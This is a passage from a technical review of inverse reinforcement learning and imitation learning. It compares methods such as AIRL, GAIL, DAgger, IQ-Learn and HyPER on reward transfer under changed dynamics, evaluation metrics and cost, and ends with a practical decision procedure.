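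Their replacement for the rank is an angle. The shaping terms that one environment cannot detect form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Two such subspaces always share the constants, so their first principal angle is zero. The second angle, θ₂, measures how far they diverge otherwise. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics loses at most

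ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, θ₂ is 84° between the ordinary and the rewired car but only 3° between the ordinary car and the wet road. If the other constants are equal, the bound is about 660 times larger for the wet road. A companion theorem covers a single expert, whose reward transfers to dynamics close enough to the original.

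These are worst-case guarantees with very large constants. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon and gets worse as the expert becomes more consistent. A grid-world experiment still showed an effect in the predicted direction. Wind pushed one expert north and the other east, and as the wind strengthened, the angle increased and the recovered rewards transferred better.

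Economists meet the same problem when they infer profits from firms' decisions. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) examines how US airlines enter routes. Even for the best-measured effect of a rival's presence, the range of values compatible with the data was 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

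### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose the dynamics for each demonstration. Villin and colleagues give a procedure for choosing from a fixed list of dynamics.

1. Request demonstrations under each of the dynamics in turn, until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. For each of the dynamics, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward.
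3. Compare this with the information collected so far, and pick the dynamics that would reveal most about the least certain part of the reward.
4. Request a demonstration there, fit the reward again to all the data, and return to step 2.

In the lane example, raising k by 1 doesn't change the log odds of steering in the ordinary car, but lowers them by 0.1 on the wet road and by 2 in the rewired car. Information grows with the square of this change, so the rule would pick the rewired car.

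After the warm-up in step 1, the worst loss over the listed dynamics shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the list can reveal, not on the list's length. Under dynamics outside the list, any part of the reward that the list can't reveal adds a loss that no amount of data removes. The proof assumes a soft-optimal expert of known randomness and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Nobody can calculate the required length of the warm-up in advance, because it depends on the unknown reward, so the experiments used a third of the demonstrations for it.

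Villin and colleagues tested the procedure on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In the "even" sets, all the dynamics differed from one another about equally, and in the "uneven" sets, some were nearly redundant.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
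| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design (earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| One policy imitating across dynamics (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the even sets, using several environments mattered far more than choosing them carefully. On the uneven sets, the choice mattered too. The version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem does not cover it. On both kinds of set, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, which is the least favourable result for inverse reinforcement learning.

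In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. All these problems were small enough to solve exactly, so the method is untested on robots.

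### Which of AIRL's claims survive

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly when AIRL's assumption of a state-only reward is enough for the expert's policy to determine the reward up to a constant. It is enough if constant functions are the only functions of the next state whose average is the same whichever action is taken, in every state.

When the dynamics are deterministic, this is equivalent to AIRL's decomposability condition, which requires chains of shared predecessors to link all the states. The original theorem therefore holds in that case, and decomposability is necessary as well as sufficient. When the dynamics are random, linked states are not always enough. For example, a shuttle might ignore its steering wheel and be on the lane 99% of the time. From the lane, it can either stay on or leave, so the on-lane and off-lane states are linked, but how a passenger turns the wheel reveals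 nothing about whether they like the lane.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose instead that P − I should have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities that one state follows another when the expert acts. They give an example with three linked states that fails this condition. The middle state leads to each of the three states a third of the time, and each outer state leads only to itself.

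The rank test can give the wrong answer because P averages over the expert's actions. If the middle state has three actions that each lead with certainty to a different state, the policy determines a state-only reward even though P fails the rank test. The shuttle and the ordinary car with a 99% steering expert have the same P, with 0.99 and 0.01 in each row, so both pass the test, but the reward is recoverable in only one of them. The proposed condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and Cao and colleagues' condition remains the one to check.

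This also weakens a later argument based on random matrices. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often the rank test succeeds when the dynamics are unknown. They draw each row of P at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I almost certainly has exactly one singular value of zero, with all the others close to 1. They conclude that AIRL does not cause the poor transfer. But in a random matrix like this, nearly every state can follow every other, whereas a robot in a maze can only reach the squares next to it. In their own simulations, wider barriers pushed the singular values further from 1. Passing the test would also not guarantee that the reward can be recovered.

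Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's policy with TRPO, which learns only from fresh experience. Several later studies switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus, and reported poor transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that SAC helped AIRL imitate the expert but harmed its recovery of the reward. They instead recover the reward with PPO, a relative of TRPO, and then train the new policy on it with SAC. In five transfers between mazes or between ant bodies, each run with five random seeds, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while using SAC in both stages did poorly.

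It is less clear why SAC spoils the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an extra term in the recovered reward that depends on the old policy and hence on the old dynamics. Their derivation assumes an expert that maximises reward alone and a learner that also maximises entropy. If both maximise entropy, as AIRL's theory assumes, the term cancels. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead attribute the problem to noise from reweighting old experience, but standard SAC does not reweight experience.

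The original argument against action-dependent rewards still holds, as does the theorem for deterministic dynamics with linked states. Other researchers have also reproduced the maze and ant transfers using a suitable optimiser. However, the claim that linked states suffice under random dynamics does not hold, and no one has yet proved that adversarial training reaches the ideal end point.

### When the expert does not fit the model

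All these theorems assume a soft-optimal expert, but people are not exactly soft-optimal. Some errors in this model are mild. For example, if the expert is twice as random as assumed, the recovered reward is half the right size, but the best action stays the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, show that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect expert with an additional error term. In the active method, this term is proportional to the expert's shortfall.

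Other errors change what the expert seems to want. Suppose a driver who wants to stay in the lane demonstrates in the rewired car, but the learner assumes normal controls. The driver drifts 99% of the time, so the learner infers that the driver wants to be off the lane. A wrong discount factor distorts the reward less obviously. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 will give up at most 0.35 now for a reward of 1 ten steps later. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers that the later reward is only 0.39. If new dynamics put that reward one step away, the learner will give up less than half as much for it as the expert would. Skalse and Abate, who analysed misspecified expert models in general, likewise found that the soft-optimal model is robust to a wrong level of randomness but not to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

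A more cautious approach is to keep every reward that could explain the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls these rewards the feasible set. For a soft-optimal expert, the set contains the rewards that produce exactly the observed policy. For an expert whose total reward may fall short of the best possible by up to t, it contains every reward under which the shortfall is at most t, so allowing for a worse expert makes the set larger. Most methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily, but Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the whole set is smallest.

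In the lane example, suppose we have demonstrations only from the ordinary car, know that k lies between 0 and 4.6, and need a policy for the rewired one. If we bet on one end of the range and the truth is at the other, we lose 4.6 at every step. The robust choice is to toss a coin, which loses at most 2.3 per step on average. This is still a poor policy, so we know before deploying it that these demonstrations are not good enough for this car and that we need more data of a different kind. The robust choice is harder to calculate in large problems, and the guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the set.

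### Retraining on the frozen reward

The easiest test to run is to freeze the reward, discard the policy trained with it, and train a new one from random weights in the original environment. This exposes rewards, like GAIL's, that worked only alongside a changing discriminator. Where episodes can end early, the test needs a control, because a constant positive reward alone can produce a fairly good policy there. A shaped reward, such as the steering reward in the lane example, passes this test easily.

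The next step is to retrain under changed dynamics, and what the test can find depends largely on which change is used. The steering reward and the lane reward produce almost the same driving on the wet road, so success there is weak evidence of transfer. With the rewired car, the two rewards immediately produce different driving. In small problems, the principal angles show which changes are demanding. In larger ones, it is safer to try several changes and report the worst result, as Villin and colleagues do.

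A transfer failure can also come from the optimiser. Zhang, Liu and colleagues retrained policies on the same PPO-recovered rewards with PPO and with SAC. Both did well when the maze was mirrored, but SAC did notably better in the harder transfers. They also tested rewards saved at several points late in training, which guards against reporting a result that depends on one lucky checkpoint.

A policy's score under new dynamics means little unless it is compared with the scores of two other policies. The first is the old policy, run unchanged. In Villin and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the single-environment reward looks respectable beside GAIL, but the cloned policy beats it. The second is a policy trained on the true reward with the same optimiser and number of steps, which shows what was achievable. AIRL's policy for the disabled ant, for example, scored well below this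 one. When the expert is a person, nobody has the true reward, so the best substitute is an independent measure such as task success or people's judgement of the result, though it can leave out things the expert cared about.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Retraining tests the reward in one environment at a time, and the result depends on the optimiser as well as the reward. Comparing the recovered reward directly with the true one avoids both problems, but the comparison has to ignore harmless differences such as shaping, which simple subtraction would count as error.

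EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first removes shaping by averaging each reward over randomly drawn states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. The table uses uniformly drawn states and actions to compare a reward of 1 for being on the lane with a reward of 1 for steering.

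| Transitions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the ordinary car | 1 | 0 |
| All combinations of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those of the rewired car | −1 | 1 |

A distance of zero on the training data is therefore not evidence that the reward transfers. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses the dynamics to remove differences that do not affect how policies rank, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then measures the distance between them. Its advantage is that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much worse a policy can get under one reward while improving under the other. STARC also gives zero for the ordinary car and its maximum for the rewired one, so the calculation should use the dynamics in which the reward will be used.

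Both measures ignore a reward's overall scale. This is reasonable for a policy that always takes the best action, but a policy trained with an entropy bonus becomes more random if the reward is scaled down. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's distance accounts for scale. Under their assumptions, the loss in an environment is bounded above and below by multiples of the squared distance that remains after removing that environment's shaping terms. All three measures require the true reward, which limits them to benchmarks.

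### Looking for exploitation

A distance averaged over many transitions can be small even if the reward is badly wrong in a few states, and a strong optimiser may find a policy that visits those states. Suppose a new road has a hard shoulder that the original road lacked. The demonstrations don't constrain the shoulder's reward, so the reward a neural network assigns to it is a guess. If that guess is higher than the reward for the lane, the learner will drive on the shoulder.

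The test is to keep training on the frozen reward well past the point where the policy looks good, while tracking both the learned reward and an independent measure of performance. If the learned reward keeps rising while performance falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward. This happened to the language model trained against a frozen discriminator. A short training run, a weak optimiser or a limit on how far the policy may move from the demonstrations can hide the problem. Watching the episodes with the highest learned reward can reveal rare exploits that an average score may miss. Even a long run tests only the behaviour that optimiser found in that environment, so a stronger optimiser or another change of dynamics requires a new test.

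## Choosing a method by what it costs and what it returns

Recovering a reward and testing it under new dynamics takes far more work than training a policy, and many tasks need only the policy. Two theoretical frameworks compare imitation methods by the policies they produce, but leave out the resources each method uses and whether it also returns a usable reward. A practical choice between methods depends on those two factors as well.

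### Moment matching

A moment is the average of some function over a policy's episodes, such as the share of time a car spends off the lane. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues described imitation as a game. A discriminator picks the function f on which the learner differs most from the expert, and the learner changes its policy to remove the difference. The remaining error ε is the largest difference over all allowed functions. How it is measured depends on the kind of method:

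- **Offline:** the average, over the expert's states, of f(s, learner's action) − f(s, expert's action).
- **Interacting with the environment:** the average of f over the learner's state-action pairs, minus its average over the expert's.
- **Querying the expert:** the average, over the learner's states, of f(s, learner's action) − f(s, expert's action).

For offline methods, f can be any possible cost-to-go function of a learner's policy, divided by T. For methods that interact with the environment, f is a cost between 0 and 1. For methods that query the expert, f is a possible cost-to-go function of the expert, divided by the recoverability u.

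The table applies these definitions to the lane clone that drifts 1% of the time when on the lane and 100% of the time when off it. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Kind of method | Examples | Bound on the extra cost | ε for the clone | Bound for the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Cloning | T²ε | 0.01 | 100 |
| Environment | MaxEnt IRL, GAIL | Tε | 0.37 | 37 |
| Environment and expert | DAgger | uTε | 0.37 | 37 |

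The clone's true extra cost is 36.6 in every row. Its offline ε is small because the expert's states don't show what happens after a mistake, and the second factor of T in the bound accounts for this. The other two values of ε already include the long stretches off the lane, so a linear bound is an advantage only if the method can make its own ε small.

Reducing ε to 0.01 can be difficult for a method that interacts with the environment. If there is an inescapable ditch beside the lane, the learner must drift on only about one step in 5,000. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a performance loss on the order of κT², even if the learner can query the expert.

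Matching whole episodes also makes the search harder. In a tree where each of 100 steps offers two actions, each leading to a new state, there are about 10³⁰ possible episodes, and the learner may have to search through them to find the expert's. Cloning and DAgger only choose between two actions at each of 100 given states, for a total of 200 options.

The choice of function matters too. In a toy task, a drone had to fly through a forest, and the expert passed trees on the left or the right. DAgger learned the average of the two actions and flew into the first tree, despite the expert's corrections. A variant whose functions rewarded swerving in either direction got through the forest.

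### Divergence minimisation

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) classifies the methods by the divergence between learner and expert that each one minimises. Its general method, f-MAX, trains a discriminator to estimate a divergence chosen from a large family and trains the policy to reduce that divergence. AIRL is the case that uses the reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures.

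The forward KL shows what cloning leaves out. It splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) = KL(d_E ‖ d_π) + the average over d_E of KL(π_E ‖ π).

Cloning minimises only the second part, which compares actions in the expert's states. For the lane clone, the second part is 0.01 and the first, which compares the states themselves, is 0.46.

| Method | Quantity it minimises | Value for the lane clone |
|---|---|---|
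| Cloning | KL(π_E ‖ π) over the expert's states | 0.01 |
| DAgger | KL(π_E ‖ π) over the states of all policies so far | Infinite |
| FAIRL | KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) | 0.47 |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E | 0.30 |
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) | Infinite |

DAgger's value is infinite because the expert's label is "steer" when the clone is off the lane, and the clone never steers there. AIRL's value is infinite because the clone visits states the expert never visits.

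*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) places DAgger under total variation instead of KL. Which divergence applies depends on the loss, which DAgger does not specify. With a deterministic expert, the total variation between the expert's and learner's action distributions is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, so it corresponds to the 0–1 loss. KL corresponds to the log loss.

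Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat cloning when demonstrations are few. It uses the forward KL, as cloning does, but compares occupancy measures, as AIRL does. It differs from AIRL only in the policy's reward, which is −h·e^h instead of h, where h is the log odds that a step came from the expert. The table gives average scores over three random seeds.

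| Method | Demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 32 | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

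FAIRL did about as well as AIRL and far better than cloning, so the gap between AIRL and cloning comes mostly from matching the expert's states and little from the direction of the KL divergence. The size of the gap is less reliable, because the demonstrations kept only every twentieth step, which puts cloning at a disadvantage.

### What each method costs

DAgger and AIRL reached similar scores in that experiment, but DAgger needed an expert to label its states, while AIRL had to learn by trial and error. Which requirement is easier to meet depends on the expert and the environment, so no single ranking of the two methods fits every case.

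Later methods do not always return more. GAIL appeared eight years after MaxEnt IRL, but of the two, only MaxEnt IRL returns a reward that a planner can reuse.

The next table gives budgets from the original experiments. Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL the same number of environment samples in their imitation tests.

| Method and task | Expert data | Environment steps | Reinforcement-learning or planning solves | Output |
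|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Pomerleau's van | Five minutes of driving | None | None | Policy |
| DAgger, Super Tux Kart | About 15,000 labels | About 15,000 | None | Policy |
| MaxEnt IRL, Pittsburgh taxis | About 1,850 trips | None, given a road map | One per reward update | Reward and policy |
| GAIL, Humanoid | 80 demonstrations, about 4,000 pairs | 75 million | No full solves, but as many steps as one | Policy |
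| AIRL, HalfCheetah | 50 demonstrations | As many as GAIL | No full solves | Policy and reward |

The tasks are too different for the rows to show which method is most efficient, but they show what each method requires. At five labels a second, labelling for DAgger took a person about 50 minutes, whereas running GAIL's 75 million steps on a real robot would take weeks.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

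In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) gave every method the same data and 20 tuning runs. The methods that interact with the environment all used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent. The scores below are averages over five random seeds, and the times are for one million steps on Hopper.

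| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 | – |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 | – |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 | 18 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 | 2,653 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 | 2,819 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 | 3,524 |

Cloning beat GAIL and AIRL on three of the four tasks and trained in 18 seconds, almost the reverse of what Ghasemipour and colleagues reported. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Keeping every twentieth step of a million leaves about 50,000 pairs, whereas 32 thinned demonstrations contain about 1,600.

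PPO also limited the adversarial methods. On Walker2D it scored less than half as much as the demonstrations, even when trained on the true reward. But PPO can't fully explain the results, because on HalfCheetah it did well with the true reward and GAIL still failed. GAIL used AIRL's reward formula in this test, so the comparison between them covers only their discriminator structures.

GMMIL, the best method overall, has no discriminator to train. Its reward for a step is the step's average similarity to the expert's state-action pairs, minus the step's average similarity to the learner's own pairs. Comparing every pair with every other took over 14 gigabytes of memory, while GAIL used about 0.6. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

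Learning a transferable reward can make imitation worse. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), GAIL scored 1,880 on HalfCheetah with 20 demonstrations, state-action AIRL scored 1,826, and state-only AIRL, the version designed for transfer, scored 121.

*ARM-IRL* (2025) tested whether a learner could reconnect critical loads on an electricity network after a disruption by operating switches and rerouting data traffic. GAIL did much worse on this combined task than on either part alone. AIRL, trained on 150,000 transitions, finished in fewer steps than the expert. This is only one application, and the other comparisons show no consistent advantage for AIRL.

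### IQ-Learn

Much of the trouble with adversarial methods comes from training a reward and a policy against each other. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) instead trains a single function Q(s,a) and calculates both from it.

1. Compute V(s) = log Σ_a e^(Q(s,a)), as in soft value iteration.
2. Set the policy to π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
3. Read off the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').
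4. Adjust Q to maximise

the average of φ(r(s,a)) over the expert's pairs − (1 − γ) × the average of V(s₀) over starting states.

One choice for φ(r) is r − αr², where α sets a penalty on large rewards. The first term of the objective favours rewards under which the expert does well. The second term penalises rewards that another policy could exploit, because V(s₀) is the highest total, including the entropy bonus, that any policy could earn under the same reward. MaxEnt IRL has to search for that best policy in its inner loop, but here it follows directly from Q. With continuous actions, the sum in step 1 usually can't be calculated exactly, so the method also trains a separate policy network.

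Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn achieved scores three to seven times those of earlier methods on Atari games, with a third of the environment steps. It can also train on recordings alone. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested IQ-Learn on simulated walking tasks, replacing some of the learner's actions at random. It did worse than cloning on some tasks and trained unstably on others. They suspect the randomness caused this, because step 3 requires an average over next states but each recorded transition contains only one.

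We still can't tell from one car's demonstrations whether the driver values staying in the lane or the steering itself. Ren and colleagues add that demonstrations from cars with different wheel friction may not yield one consistent Q-function, because Q depends on the dynamics.

Language models avoid both problems because their dynamics are fixed and deterministic. The network already calculates the sum in step 1 when it turns its scores into probabilities. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models and draws on IQ-Learn.

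IQ-Learn is closely related to ordinary fine-tuning. Step 2 means that Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Without discounting, the rewards along one recorded response therefore add up to

log π(a₁|s₁) + … + log π(a_T|s_T) + V(s₁),

because the other values of V cancel and V is zero at the end. Step 4 subtracts V(s₁). With no penalty on the reward, what remains is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises. The penalty adds a link between neighbouring tokens, because each reward depends on the values before and after the token.

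### Starting from the expert's states

Inverse reinforcement learning can also need fewer environment steps if a simulator starts the learner in states from the demonstrations, since these include states that a good policy visits. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods need on the order of |A|^T steps in the worst case, where |A| is the number of actions.

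One of their algorithms, MMDP, trains a separate policy for each step, working backwards:

1. Put the simulator in a state that the expert reached at the last step, and train a policy for that step against the reward that separates it most from the expert.
2. Move one step earlier, try actions from the expert's states there, and let the policies already trained finish the episode.
3. Repeat until the first step.

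The number of environment steps is now polynomial in T. The performance gap to the expert can again grow as T²ε, because the learner trains from states it may not reach on its own. The algorithm can still avoid mistakes that cloning makes.

A road has three rows, and only the bottom one is bad. The expert stays in the middle row, but the policy for step 2 sometimes moves down a row by mistake. Cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle at step 1, so the mistake puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. Because the same mistake occurs during MMDP's training, MMDP learns to move to the top row at step 1, and slipping down then only takes it to the middle.

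FILTER, a practical method, starts some practice runs from the expert's states and the rest from the normal start. It learned faster than a strong version of GAIL in four of five environments. An even split between the two kinds of start worked best for walking, while always starting from the expert's states worked best in mazes. FILTER requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a real robot can't do.

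Ren and colleagues remove this requirement. They argue that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards the discriminator picks, so it doesn't need the best policy for each candidate reward. Their method HyPE therefore mixes the expert's recorded transitions with the learner's own when estimating the value of actions, which gives the learner examples of good behaviour from the start. HyPER also learns a model of the dynamics and starts practice inside that model from the expert's states.

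On walking tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than the alternatives. HyPER used 150,000 environment steps, compared with one million for the others. In a large maze, the earlier interactive methods earned no reward, and HyPE did worse than cloning. HyPER beat cloning, and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the environment steps that HyPE needed with restarts from the expert's states.

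These experiments evaluate only the policies, so they do not show whether a frozen reward from FILTER, HyPE or HyPER would train a good policy under new dynamics.

### Experts the learner cannot match

Practising from the expert's states helps little if the learner cannot reach them. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage the first half. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It cites a result that, when the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, the number of environment steps or expert queries needed can grow exponentially with the horizon without further assumptions.

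Their method, GUITAR, needs a condition on how flexible the learner's policy class is. Take the learner's current policy and a candidate reward. At the expert's states, compare the improvement from the best possible actions with the improvement from the best policy in the class. The largest average difference, over all policies and rewards, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations, the gap to the expert is at most

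Tε_Π + T²ε_opt + T√(log N_R / n),

where ε_opt is the error of the policy search, N_R is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More practice reduces the second and third terms but not the first, which reflects what the learner is unable to do. The learner may still do well without copying the expert's actions, provided other actions available to it are nearly as good.

GUITAR can also start practice from states in other recordings, such as imperfect runs by the same robot. In theory, the most useful recordings cover the states that the best policy the learner can carry out would visit. In one test, a four-legged robot had to solve a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that succeeded.

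In a second test, the expert and the learner had different limb lengths and joint ranges, so the simulator could not place the learner in the expert's states. Starting from states that suited the learner's body made training faster.

The main experiments favour the method because those states came from the best policy available to the learner, which nobody has before training. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake. If the learner can query the expert, it can instead use OVI, which only requires it to represent the expert's value function.

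### A decision procedure

The following order tries cheap methods first and adds a cost only when there is a reason for it.

1. **Decide what the training must return.** A policy is enough if the learner will act under the same dynamics as the expert. If the dynamics will change, plan for a reward or for new demonstrations after the change.
2. **Clone the expert and run full episodes.** This is the cheapest method and provides a baseline for all the others.
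3. **Find out why the clone fails, if it does.** If it does badly from the first steps, it probably needs more data or a larger policy class. If it starts well and drifts away from the expert's states, it needs data from its own states.
4. **Query the expert if that is practical.** This works best if the expert can give consistent corrections and recover from the learner's mistakes.
5. **Otherwise, use environment steps if they are cheap and safe.** FILTER suits a simulator that can start in any state, and HyPER suits dynamics that a program can learn accurately. HyPE needs neither. If the learner cannot reach the expert's states, add recordings of what it can do, as GUITAR does.
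6. **Recover a reward only if something will use it.** MaxEnt IRL suits problems with a known model and a manageable number of states, while AIRL can work without a model. Both need demonstrations that reveal which reward is right, and the result needs testing under changed dynamics.

Suppose a person guides a robot arm by remote control to insert a plug, and the same arm will later do the job alone. The dynamics stay the same, so a policy is enough and there is no need to recover a reward. A good first attempt is a behavioural clone that predicts short chunks of actions, particularly if the controller keeps the arm stable between observations. About fifty full trials would show how often and where the clone fails.

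If the clone drifts, the person can watch and take over when the plug is about to miss, as in human-gated DAgger. Labelling recordings with the correct actions afterwards is less promising because people often label inconsistently. If nobody has time to supervise, adding noise during new demonstrations can provide some examples of recovery.

Adversarial training on the real arm is hard to justify. At 20 steps a second, one million steps take 14 hours of continuous movement, and even HyPER's 150,000 take two hours, not counting the time to reset the plug. These step counts come from simulated walking, so plugging in a connector could need more. With an accurate simulator, the same steps would take much less time.

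The person may also feel or see something that the arm's sensors miss, such as the plug catching on an edge. More demonstrations of the same kind would not fix that. It might help to add a force sensor, or to demonstrate a slower method that works with the camera alone.

**A vehicle whose dynamics will change.** Suppose a company has recordings of people driving an empty van and wants a controller for the same van with heavy loads. The loaded van takes longer to stop and responds more slowly to the wheel. The first test is to run a policy cloned from the recordings in a simulation of the loaded van, because the policy may still work if the change in dynamics is small.

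If the clone fails and only one load matters, recording new demonstrations in the loaded van is probably the simplest solution. Recovering a reward makes more sense if the van will carry many different loads, because a planner can reuse it for each one. Engineers usually have a model of how a van moves, which favours MaxEnt IRL or a related method with a planner. IQ-Learn is a poor choice if the recordings mix several loads, because its Q-function includes the dynamics.

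The recordings should cover at least two loads that make people drive differently. The reward also has to include everything the drivers care about. For example, if they dislike hard braking, a state-only reward needs the van's acceleration in the state.

The company should then freeze the reward, use it to train or plan for a load that was not in the recordings, and test the old clone under the same load. If the new controller does no better than the clone, recovering the reward was not worth the expense, and the company should spend its next budget on recording drivers in the loaded van.
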